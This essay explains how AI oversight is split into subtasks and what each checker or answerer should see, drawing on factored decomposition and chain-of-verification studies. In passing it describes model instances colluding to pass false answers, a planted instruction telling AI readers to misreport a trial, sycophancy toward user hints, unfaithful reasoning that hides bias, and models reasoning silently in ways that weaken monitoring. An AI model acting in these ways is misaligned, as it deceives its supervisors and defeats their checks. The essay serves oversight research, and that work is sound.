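# What Each Subtask Should See When AI Oversight Is Split into Parts

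## How oversight is split into subtasks, and what each one sees

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long, too technical or too costly for the supervisor to check directly. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the problem of giving accurate training supervision to increasingly powerful models. In the paper's legal example, a developer trains a language model to read hundreds of pages of company records and decide which laws the company has broken. The model answers only yes or no for each law, but an expert would have to read the records carefully to confirm its answers, which is a lot of work for a single training label. A common response is to split the checking into subtasks that a person or a weaker model can do well, give each one to a separate worker, and combine the results. The designer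 must then decide what each worker can read, and that choice affects both the errors the scheme catches and the errors it introduces.

### Why check in parts

Another reason to split oversight is that people judge some kinds of work badly however long they spend on it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding from a large body of research whether a new model is safe to deploy. Splitting such a task may produce subtasks that people judge more reliably, and the verdicts on these are then used to judge the main task. But Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting helps only as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and they regard it as an open question how far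 AI safety research meets that condition.

A third reason is that one person may not have all the necessary knowledge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses the case where no single expert can verify a whole output. Its method keeps the task whole and divides the supervision by field of expertise, which suits work that doesn't split naturally into parts.

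Even when work can be split, the pieces are rarely fully separate. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) splits the task of defending a computer network into three subtasks: considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two kinds of attack might interact. Different people could do the first two without talking to each other, but whoever does the third needs to know something about both.

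### Terms

An *instance* is one run of a model, or one person, working on one subtask. Its *context* is everything it can read while working: instructions, documents, earlier messages, and the results of other instances. Two instances of the same model share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour), but their contexts may have nothing in common.

An *orchestrator* splits the task, writes a *brief* describing each instance's subtask, and receives the results. A *subagent* is an instance that an orchestrator starts for one subtask, usually with a fresh context. In the coding tool Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent works from a message that the main instance writes and does not see the earlier conversation. A *checker* is an instance that decides whether a claim or a piece of work is right. An *integrator*, often the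 orchestrator itself, combines the subtasks' results into a final answer or verdict. The *candidate answer* is the output under review. A *sibling output* is the result of another subtask under the same parent task. The *context partition* is the rule that determines what information each instance sees.

### Where the idea came from

Much of the thinking about context partitions in AI oversight goes back to Paul Christiano. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, a training method in which a person answers hard questions by delegating to copies of a model. The person, H, receives a question Q and thinks of a useful subquestion Q₁. A copy of the current model, X, returns an answer A₁. After k rounds of this, H writes an answer A to Q. H and the copies form a composite system, Amplify^H(X), which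 should do somewhat better than X alone.

The developers then train X to predict the composite system's answers, and use the improved X as the assistant from then on. At first X answers at random and the person does all the work. Once X has learned the simplest answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions. X then learns those answers, and the process repeats. A second model learns to imitate how the person asks subquestions and combines the answers, so that nobody has to do this by hand for every training example. If all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

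Iterated amplification already divided context unevenly. Christiano and colleagues considered questions about very large bodies of material, such as the greatest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person may be able to divide such a question into subquestions without understanding the whole document, even though answering it requires that understanding. They could therefore keep the main question in mind and look at small parts of the document as needed. In the version Christiano and colleagues built, a hand-coded algorithm replaced the person. The copies of X had access to all the material but worked on each question without seeing the others, because the questions "ought to be independent".

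Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. They thought the method could work despite this, because even a small improvement over a single copy gives X something to learn from. The trained model also doesn't have to keep the division into parts, which serves only to generate the training data.

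In 2018, the non-profit research organisation Ought began studying how human workers could solve a problem through small, mostly self-contained contributions without seeing the whole. Ought calls this *factored cognition*. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer, and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes of subjective time, but works so fast that you get the answer at once. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, there are 10,000 assistants two levels down and a million three levels down, yet none of them has more than 15 minutes to learn what the problem is about. Ought wanted to know which tasks such an arrangement could and could not accomplish.

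Ought studied what a group can do "if each person only has minimal context", in the words of a research update that Owain Evans shared. Its software gave each participant a workspace with one question, and they could answer it or pass subquestions to others. Ought (2018) also limited the number of characters that could enter or leave a workspace. Some participants, whom Ought called oracles, had full background information. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works, which left the more interesting ones to participants without that information. Ought (2020) later tried the approach on arguments, with judges who each saw only one step.

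Ought kept contexts narrow partly to save people time, but also to produce a record of human deliberation from which a machine-learning system could learn. Such a record is useful for this only if it contains the information the person was using, and someone who has spent a month on a problem has knowledge that no log captures. Designers of current systems often narrow contexts for a different reason, which is to make reviewers independent. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a reviewer that starts fresh does not inherit the assumptions or blind spots of the conversation that produced the work. The two motives can lead to different choices about what each subtask sees. A log needs to show everything the worker saw, including the answer under review if the worker saw it, whereas an independent reviewer may need to work without seeing that answer.

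### The design question

*Confirmation bias* (2025) surveys earlier oversight proposals and observes that they vary in how the systems interact and in what information they can access. The table below covers information access for four roles. "Needed" marks information without which the role makes little sense. "Open" means the designer decides whether to provide the information.

| Role | Original question | Candidate answer | Sibling outputs | Source documents |
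|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question writer | Needed: the parts come from it | Open: questions can follow the answer's own steps or ignore them | Open: later questions can build on earlier results | Open: it may be possible to divide a question without reading everything |
| Answerer of a part | Open: the part may be clear without it | Open: the answerer can work from the documents alone | Open: some parts depend on others | Needed, at least the passages that bear on the part |
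| Checker | Open: it explains why the claim matters, and may also suggest the expected verdict | Open: all of it, one claim from it, or none | Open: other checkers' verdicts may help or mislead | Open: all, an excerpt, or only the argument to be judged |
| Integrator | Needed: it determines how to weigh the parts | Needed for a verdict on that answer | Needed: they are the material to combine | Open: useful when the parts disagree |

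The entries leave out some differences in how much a checker sees. It may see a whole answer with its reasoning, a single number from the answer, or nothing. A checker that sees nothing of the answer works out its own result, and the integrator compares the two. Order also matters, since a checker can commit to a result before seeing the candidate answer.

### An illustration: three drug trials

In an invented example, an AI system reports that drug A lowers blood pressure more than drug B, and cites three trials with differences of 4, 3 and 1 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Each figure is the fall in pressure on A minus the fall on B, so a positive number favours A. The simple mean is (4 + 3 + 1) / 3, or about 2.67 mmHg. A real meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials, would usually give more weight to the more precise ones. The third figure is wrong, because pressure in that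 trial fell by 8 mmHg on A and by 9 on B. The difference should be minus 1, which makes the correct mean 2 mmHg.

An orchestrator assigns each trial to a separate checker. Suppose first that it includes the system's figure, 1, in the third checker's brief and asks whether the figure is right. The checker finds an 8 and a 9 in the trial report, sees that they differ by 1, and confirms the figure it has already read.

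Suppose instead that the brief withholds the figure and asks only how far apart the two drugs were. Without the sign convention, this checker may subtract A from B and report 9 − 8 = 1. The integrator sees that this matches the candidate answer and lets the mean of 2.67 stand. The first checker returned the same wrong number because it had seen the figure, while this one did so because it lacked the sign convention. The integrator cannot tell from the number alone which mistake produced it. If the second checker had handled the first trial, subtracting in the same order would have produced −4 and a false alarm.

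If the checkers find the error, its effect on the verdict depends on the original question. Drug A still lowers pressure more by the simple mean, so the answer to "which drug lowers pressure more on average?" doesn't change. The answer to "by how much?" is a third too high, and the answer to "does A do better in every trial?" changes from yes to no. An integrator that receives only the corrected figures can't determine which of these questions the user asked.

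Reversed signs occur in real reviews. *The Effect of Disease Modifying Therapies on Disability Progression in Multiple Sclerosis*, a 2019 overview of meta-analyses, found two whose results were accidentally inverted. The reviewers noticed because the effects in the charts contradicted their expectations, and they confirmed the mistake from the raw data. To catch and confirm the error, they needed both some idea of the expected result and access to the sources. The same expectation could also make a reviewer less likely to question an error that matched it.

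### Four kinds of failure

The first checker's mistake is an example of *contamination*, which is an error, bias or hostile instruction that enters an instance's work because of something it was shown. When a checker drifts towards an answer it has already seen, as this one did, the contamination is called *anchoring*. Contamination can also come from a sibling's report or a source document. If someone had planted a sentence in the third trial report telling AI readers to record the result as favourable, a checker that obeyed it would be contaminated even without seeing the candidate answer, and its report could pass the instruction on. Anthropic has Claude Code scan subagents' reports because of this danger.

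*Correlated error* is the same mistake made by several instances that did not communicate, because they share training or inputs. Three checkers might read the third trial separately and all report 1 because the software that converted the report to text dropped a minus sign. Hiding the checkers' outputs from one another would not prevent this, since they all read the same faulty file. Suppose each checker has a one in ten chance of losing the sign. If the mistakes are independent, all three checkers make them together one time in a thousand, but if the cause is always the faulty conversion, they do so one time in ten. Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to shared weights, training data and training processes, to biases common among human reviewers, and to shared assumptions and methods. They treat these separately from deliberate sabotage, and point out that an assessment can be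 badly overconfident even when each piece of evidence is correct, if whoever combines the evidence treats it as independent.

*Collusion* means that instances coordinate to get a false result accepted. In the example, the instance that wrote the answer and the instance that checks it would both have access to the correct figure, minus 1, but the checker would approve the "1" anyway. From outside, this may look the same as a correlated error, because in both cases the reports agree and are wrong. The two differ in what the instances do with the information they have. Christiano and colleagues expected teams of model copies to avoid the conflicts of interest found in human organisations, because developers would train every copy exclusively to solve the problem it is given. Collusion becomes a concern when training has taught the copies some other aim, such as winning approval for each other's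 work.

The second checker's mistake belongs to the last kind, *coherence loss*, in which an instance makes an error because it lacked information held elsewhere in the system. The checker read the right document and subtracted correctly, but it did not know which way round the other instances were subtracting. Researchers who combine trials take precautions against this. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of a standard handbook on systematic reviews, note that results taken from study reports may need conversion to a consistent format. *Influence of pilot and small trials in meta-analyses of behavioral interventions* recoded every effect so that a positive number meant improvement in the intervention group, whichever direction the original scale ran.

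Contamination and coherence loss seem to call for opposite remedies, because contamination comes from showing an instance too much and coherence loss from showing it too little. In the drug example, one sentence in the brief deals with both: "Report the fall on A minus the fall on B, in mmHg, with a minus sign if B did better." This tells the checker the convention without giving it a figure to copy. But the orchestrator can write that sentence only if it foresees that the direction of subtraction might cause trouble. If the third trial had measured pressure at a different time of day from the other two, the orchestrator might not have known to mention it, and a checker reading only that trial would have had no reason to ask.

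## Hiding the original question from those who answer its parts

The way people ask a question often reveals the answer they expect. In the drug example, the user might write, "I'm fairly sure A works better than B. Do these three trials confirm it?" An instance that reads this message before the third trial report has a reason, unrelated to the trial, to expect a positive number. If the orchestrator sends only the report and asks how far pressure fell on each drug, the instance doesn't know what the user hopes to hear.

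Hiding the question is attractive because it can work even when nobody has recognised the bias. The designer doesn't need to list the ways users slant their questions, or train the model to resist them. An instance can't be swayed by a suggestion it never sees, but the subquestion may carry the suggestion too. This is a large exception, because the slant may lie in the wording of the question, where nobody can simply delete it. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), a paper on confirmation bias in language models, pairs the neutral question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" with "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" The seeds are harmless, but an instance that takes the loaded version at face value will look for a harm.

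Supervisors have another reason to want the question hidden. A supervisor can read a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, to see how the model reached that answer. This helps only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models justified answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias, so a supervisor could find the justification plausible and miss what had influenced the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether answering the parts of a question in separate contexts would make the written reasoning more faithful.

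### Factored decomposition step by step

They call their method *factored decomposition*. The same model does every stage, but the stages have different contexts. One question in their prompts asks for the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the NBA's all-time scoring record, and offers the options James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor. The method might handle it like this:

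1. An instance reads the question and the options and lists subquestions, which may refer to one another's answers. The list could be "Which player has the NBA's all-time scoring record?", "Who is the wife of [answer 1]?" and "What was the maiden name of [answer 2]?"
2. The system takes the subquestions that don't refer to any others, here only the one about the record, and puts each to the model in a fresh context. That context holds general instructions, some worked examples and the subquestion. The model answers "LeBron James".
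3. The question-writing instance receives this answer and updates its list. It can copy a subquestion, drop it, or replace a reference with the answer, so the next subquestion becomes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?"
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the question-writing instance signals that it has the information it needs.
5. An integrator reads the original question, the options and the full list of subquestions and answers, and chooses an option. The correct one is Brinson.

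The original question, q, includes anything the user added to it. In factored decomposition, the model answers the i-th subquestion, qᵢ, from qᵢ alone, so a suggestion in q can affect the answer, aᵢ, only by changing the wording of qᵢ.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with a method that produces the same kind of list in a single context. One instance writes and answers subquestions one at a time until it is ready to choose an option. It produces each answer aᵢ from q and everything it has written so far, so it can always see the user's suggestion. They also tested ordinary chain of thought, which uses one context but has no set format. Unlike these methods, chain-of-verification starts with a draft answer, and the model writes questions to check it.

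Comparing chain of thought with one-context decomposition gives a rough estimate of the effect of the question-and-answer format, and comparing one-context with factored decomposition gives a rough estimate of the effect of separate contexts. The estimates are rough because factored decomposition also uses different prompts and more calls to the model.

### The 2023 experiment

The model was built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from that year, and had been fine-tuned by Anthropic with human feedback. The researchers drew 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice test sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA have questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether two bands had the same number of members. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

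The researchers then introduced two kinds of bias. In the suggested-answer test, the user says a wrong option is probably correct and adds, "but I'm curious to hear what you think". In the always-A test, they rearranged the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A. They scored only questions whose right answer was not A, since a model that had picked up the pattern would choose A too often. They read samples of the model's reasoning and found essentially no mention of either bias, so they treated a drop in accuracy as evidence that something missing from the written reasoning had influenced the answer.

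The table gives their results. Higher truncation and corruption scores mean that the final answer depends more on the written reasoning.

| Measure | Chain of thought | One-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without bias (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Change in accuracy, suggested wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy, always-A examples (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
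| Mean of the two changes (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption score (% of answers changed) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

Splitting the question within one context barely reduced accuracy, but answering the parts in separate contexts, as factored decomposition does, reduced it by a further 3.8 points. Factored decomposition still did better on average than a prompt with worked examples and no written reasoning, which averaged 79.7%. On OpenBookQA, however, it scored 85.7%, against 88.0% for that simpler prompt. Many elementary science questions may have little to split, in which case the method mostly adds chances for error.

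Splitting raised accuracy far more in an early test by EleutherAI, a research group, in which GPT-3 evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions. On the simplest of these, GPT-3 got 22.0% right when it worked out the parts in separate queries and 2.8% when it answered directly, without writing out its reasoning. That baseline is much easier to beat than chain of thought, and the test did not measure bias.

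### Separate contexts reduced the bias

Nearly all the difference in the mean bias figures comes from the suggested-answer test. The always-A pattern hardly affected any of the three methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the 2.1-point gain for factored decomposition is noise. The claim that separate contexts reduce bias therefore depends mainly on results for one kind of bias, an explicit hint from the user.

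On that test, one-context decomposition lost 29.1 points of accuracy, which was 7.8 more than chain of thought lost and also more than the 16.6 lost by the prompt with worked examples and no reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had thought that the format alone might reduce the loss, because it might be harder for a model to write biased subquestions and answers than a biased argument. The loss fell to 9.2 points when the model answered the subquestions without the user's message in its context.

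A designer who asks a single instance to "break the question into parts" should therefore not expect it to become less suggestible. Its list of subquestions and answers looks like the output of factored decomposition, and a supervisor who reads only the list may not be able to tell which method produced it. In the paper's example, which asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, both methods produce the same two subquestions and the same two dates.

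Whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often users suggest wrong answers. When every question comes with a wrong suggestion, subtracting the losses from the accuracies in the table gives 64.7% for chain of thought, 56.5% for one-context decomposition and 72.6% for factored decomposition. If a share p of questions comes with a wrong suggestion and the rest come with none, chain of thought scores 86.0 − 21.3p and factored decomposition scores 81.8 − 9.2p. These are equal when p = 4.2 / 12.1, or about 35%. Real users also suggest right answers, which would favour the method that follows suggestions more readily and so raise the threshold. By accuracy alone, factored decomposition would have been a poor default for this model, though a supervisor might accept some loss in exchange for reasoning that is easier to trust.

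### Truncation and corruption

The bias tests show that something outside the written reasoning affects the answer. Truncation and corruption tests also measure faithfulness, but they do it by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer may not have depended on the reasoning.

For the truncation test, the researchers cut off each piece of reasoning after every step, starting with no steps, and asked the model to answer from what was left. They plotted how often it gave the same answer as with the full reasoning. The score is the area between this curve and a horizontal line at 100%. In an invented example, a model reaches its final answer 80% of the time with no reasoning, 90% with half of it and 100% with all of it. The gaps below the line are 20, 10 and 0 percentage points, so the area is ½ × (20 + 10)/2 + ½ × (10 + 0)/2 = 10, close to the score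 for chain of thought. If the percentages were 60, 80 and 100 instead, the area would be 20, close to the score for factored decomposition.

For the corruption test, an instance in a separate context inserted a mistake into one step. The model then rewrote all the later steps and answered again. The researchers did this at three random places in each piece of reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. In the basketball example, the planted mistake might be that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar holds the scoring record. The next subquestion would then ask about his wife, and the error would carry through to the end. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had expected decomposition to do well here, because each subquestion is often clearly linked to the answers before it.

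The format raises the corruption score from 9.6 to 28.7, and separate contexts add only 4.9 points. The format barely changes the truncation score, but separate contexts raise it by 8.8 points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescaled the measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them, which puts one-context decomposition ahead of chain of thought overall. That ranking depends on weighting the measures equally. A designer who worries mainly about leading questions would rank chain of thought higher.

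### Bias that travels in the subquestion

Factored decomposition keeps the user's message from the instances that answer the parts, but the instance that writes the subquestions has read it. Suppose that in the drug example the user's confidence in A influences this instance, and it asks, "How much more did A lower pressure than B in the third trial?" The answerer finds that A lowered pressure by 8 mmHg and B by 9, and may well report 1. It would then be making the error that the user's message invites, without having seen the message. The neutral brief described earlier allows for either result because it asks for a minus sign if B did better.

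*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) gives some idea of how often this kind of leak happens. Xiao and Yu built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents and asked models questions about them. The models wrote their own search queries and chose which documents to open, with up to eight searches and openings in total. In some runs, the user proposed a wrong answer at the start. Like an isolated answerer, the search tool receives only the query, so if a wrong proposal changes what the tool returns, the proposal must have affected the queries.

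Two models leaked the user's bias into the questions they wrote. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and documents supporting the correct answer turned up less often in their search results, by 55.5 and 41.0 points respectively. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no such loss of accuracy, and their searches found opposing evidence about as often as before. Because leakage depends on the model, a designer has to test the one that will write the questions.

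*Failing to Falsify* (2026) draws the same distinction in more general terms. Most earlier work on confirmation bias in language models studied how a model judges the evidence it is given, whereas this paper studies which evidence a model looks for. Separate contexts can keep the user's view from biasing how evidence is judged, but an instance that has seen that view still chooses what to ask.

Some ways of writing subquestions make a leak less likely. The model in the 2023 experiment often wrote a subquestion for every answer option and worked by elimination, as its worked examples had taught it to do. The other options are then still considered even if the user has named one. A second reader could also check the subquestions before anyone answers them. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports an inspection of 120 model-written decompositions, in which researchers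 judged whether each was consistent with the original question and kept its chain of reasoning steps. The paper concludes that automatic decomposition is less dependable with weaker models. But a check for consistency with the question would not catch a false premise that came from the question. For example, "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" can be split consistently into subquestions about which toxins the seeds contain and how much of them is dangerous, which still assume that the seeds are toxic.

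Poorly written subquestions can also make isolation look more effective than it is. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran a further test in which users introduced themselves and their opinions before asking about politics, philosophy or language technology. A model that ignored the user's views should disagree with them about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition, compared with 4.7% with chain of thought and 5.2% with one-context decomposition. After reading the transcripts, the researchers doubted that this was a real success for separate contexts. The model was openly trying to work out what the user believed and answer accordingly, and factored decomposition probably hindered it only because the subquestions left out necessary details about the user. Better subquestions would have included those details, and the apparent benefit would have shrunk.

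### Bias that returns with the integrator

The integrator also has to read the original question, so in the suggested-answer test it could see the user's hint next to answers produced without the hint. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that it could still favour the answers that fitted the hint, though they expected this to do less damage than bias in the answers themselves. Their results don't show how much of the remaining 9.2-point loss arose at this stage and how much came from the subquestions. Running the final step again with the hint deleted from the question would show this, because any remaining loss would have to come from the subquestions.

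Xiao and Yu's results suggest that a late influence of this kind is common. When the user made a wrong proposal, accuracy fell by 15.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 21.2 for GLM-5 and 21.5 for MiniMax M2.5. Yet their searches found opposing evidence almost exactly as often as they did without the proposal. The proposal therefore affected what these models chose to read or what they concluded, rather than their queries. A single instance carried out every step in this experiment, so an integrator that receives finished answers from others might behave differently.

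Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested an arrangement with a separate integrator. They showed models 499 pictures of strange scenes, each with a question and a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. In the main version, one call to the model, the witness, described the picture without seeing the sentence. A second call, the arbiter, then read the question, the sentence and the witness's report, with instructions to prefer the report wherever it contradicted the sentence and the witness was confident. In a comparison version, the witness also saw the sentence. The witness saw the question in both versions, so the experiment tested the effect of hiding a misleading sentence rather than the question.

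Hiding the sentence from the witness raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 63.7% to 84.2%. Four other models gained between 3.5 and 8.2 points, and Kimi-K2.5 lost 5.2. An integrator that sees misleading text can therefore do well if it also has a report made without that text and a rule for weighing the two. However, much of the improvement came from using two stages. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when it read everything at once, so using two calls added 55.8 points before Lai and Huang hid anything from the witness.

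The benefit also depended on which model wrote the misleading text. Lai and Huang had a different model write the false sentences for 100 of the pictures. GPT-5.1 still did better with the witness and arbiter, but three of the four models tested did best when they read everything together. Kimi-K2.5 scored 88% when it read everything together and 72% when the sentence was hidden. Lai and Huang suggest that text can help some models make sense of a picture, even when the text is wrong.

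### What the faithfulness scores can't settle

Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy. *Lie to Me* (2026) shows how much the choice of proxy matters. It reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that had influenced its answers, while an earlier study had found 39% for the same model. The paper attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

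The truncation and corruption scores also have weaknesses. If a model notices a planted mistake and silently corrects it, it will give its original answer, and the test will count it as having ignored its reasoning. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, finds that such silent corrections are more likely on tasks where a local error must be fixed before the reasoning can reach a conclusion. Unstable answers, on the other hand, raise both scores. The subanswers in factored decomposition sometimes supported more than one option, so a small edit could change which one the integrator chose, and some of the method's lead may come from this instability.

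A simpler flaw in the bias test is that it counts every extra wrong answer, including errors that have nothing to do with the hint. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) instead suggests an option that is neither correct nor the model's own answer without the hint, and measures how often the model's answer matches it. The 2023 experiment could have done this on HotpotQA and StrategyQA only for questions that the model answered correctly without the hint, because the questions had only two options. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say this two-option format probably skewed the suggested-answer results for both test sets.

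They also said that better tools, perhaps ones that examine a model's internal computations, might change their conclusions. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is an early example of this kind of work. It combines corrupting individual steps with analyzing the model's internal states, but it studies reasoning only in a single context, so it does not show whether separate contexts help.

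### Newer models and unwritten reasoning

The 2023 figures describe one model, now several generations old, on short multiple-choice questions. No one appears to have published a repeat of the three-way comparison on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer. Their results may well differ. Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure how further training would affect the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, and *RFEval* finds that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make written reasoning less faithful. The problem is also smaller for some newer models. In Xiao and Yu's test, a wrong suggestion did not lower Opus 5's accuracy, so hiding it would correct little.

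Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

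This trend looks likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without written steps when their base model is better at predicting text, which is the goal of the first stage of training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link.

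This has two consequences for factored decomposition. First, the list of subquestions and answers now records a smaller share of the work. In 2023 a subquestion typically asked for a single fact, and its answer showed most of what the model had done. An instance that can silently do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics may settle a whole subtask, with all its judgement calls, and return one line. Second, a separate context still keeps hints from influencing an instance that doesn't write down its reasoning, because the instance can't use a hint it never received. It may guess the larger question from its part, but if the part is worded neutrally, it will seldom learn which answer the user favours. As written reasoning becomes less informative, controlling what an instance reads becomes relatively more valuable.

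That protection covers only the instances that answer the parts. The integrator sees the whole question, and a strong model may answer it without using the list of answers it is supposed to rely on. The user's hint could then shape the verdict directly while the isolated answers go unused. The truncation test is an easy way to check for this. The designer gives the integrator the question with an empty list and measures how often its verdict stays the same. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the integrator ignores the list, since a capable model may reach the right answer either way. Questions with a wrong hint are more informative. If the integrator returns the hinted answer both with and without the list, the isolation didn't help.

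## Hiding the candidate answer from those who check it

A candidate answer can sway a checker in the same way as a user's hint, and it is usually more specific. In the drug example, the checker that had read "1" in its brief confirmed it. Withholding the answer removes that suggestion, but some kinds of checking require seeing the answer.

Some checking means working out a fact again, which an instance can do for the third trial from the report alone. Other checking means finding the flaw in a particular argument, proof or program, and the reviewer has to read it to do that. A reviewer who hasn't read a program can write a second one and show that the two give different outputs, but can't say which line of the first is wrong.

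*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides the search for flaws between two roles that both see the problem and the solution. An error proposer lists possible errors, each with a reason why it might invalidate the solution. A validator then takes one proposed error and decides whether it is real and serious. The paper's rationale is that assessing one specific objection is easier than assessing a whole solution. Neither role can be done without seeing the solution, so a designer can hide only context, such as who wrote the solution, the conversation that produced it and what earlier reviewers thought.

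### Chain-of-verification

The best-known method for checking facts without the candidate answer is *chain-of-verification*, from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. One model does all the work:

1. It drafts an answer to the user's query.
2. It reads the query and the draft, and writes questions that test the draft's claims.
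3. It answers those questions.
4. It reads the draft, the questions and their answers, and writes a revised answer.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. The model then writes a question about where each was born, answers Chicago and Boston, and drops both from the list. The model has to see the draft when it writes the questions, since they are about the draft's claims. The variants differ in what the model sees when it answers them.

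| Variant | Context for answering a verification question | Comparison with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The query, the draft, and the questions and answers so far | Left to the final prompt |
| Two-step | All the questions, without the draft | Left to the final prompt |
| Factored | One question, without the draft or the other questions | Left to the final prompt |
| Factor+revise | As in factored | A separate prompt for each question, containing the draft, the question and its answer |

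The model in these experiments answered from memory, but in the drug example it would also have the trial reports. Suppose the draft gives the three differences as 4, 3 and 1, and the model writes the same question for each trial: "What was the fall on A minus the fall on B, in mmHg, with a minus sign if B did better?"

In the joint variant, the model answers with the draft still in its context. It can find the 8 and the 9 in the third report, but the draft's figure "1" is also in the context a few lines earlier, and the model may repeat it. In the two-step variant, a new prompt contains the three questions and the reports but no draft, so the model has no "1" to copy. But it still answers all three questions in one context, and having written 4 and 3 may make it more likely to write another positive number. The factored variant gives each question its own context with only the relevant report,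 and the model returns −1.

The final prompt then contains the draft's 4, 3 and 1 and the new answers 4, 3 and −1. The model has to detect the mismatch while rewriting the answer, and a missing minus sign is easy to overlook. Factor+revise adds a prompt that only compares the draft's figure for the third trial with the new answer. The final prompt includes the result, which is that the two are inconsistent. The revised answer gives the correct mean of 2 mmHg.

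None of the variants would reliably catch the error if the question left out the sign convention, since an isolated answerer could again return 1. It would be safer to ask, "How far did pressure fall on each drug?" The answer, 8 on A and 9 on B, doesn't depend on a sign convention, and the comparison prompt can include the subtraction.

### Results for Llama 65B

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the variants on Llama 65B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. *Precision* is the share of listed items that are correct. *F1* combines precision with recall, the share of all correct items that the model lists. *FactScore* is the percentage of facts in a biography that an automatic checker marks as supported by reference texts.

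| Test | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Wikidata (precision) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Harder lists from Wikipedia categories (precision) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| Questions with several answers (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies (FactScore) | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on every test, but by different amounts. On the Wikidata lists, most of the improvement came from asking verification questions, which raised precision by 0.12 even with the draft in view. On the harder lists, asking the questions with the draft in view raised precision by only 0.03, and hiding the draft added another 0.06 or 0.07.

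Neither the two-step nor the factored variant is clearly better. Each did better on one set of lists, and the sets have only 56 and 55 questions. Some of the figures also look wrong. The paper reports a precision of 0.21 for the two-step variant on the harder lists, but it also reports an average of 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong items per answer, which would make the precision about 0.49.

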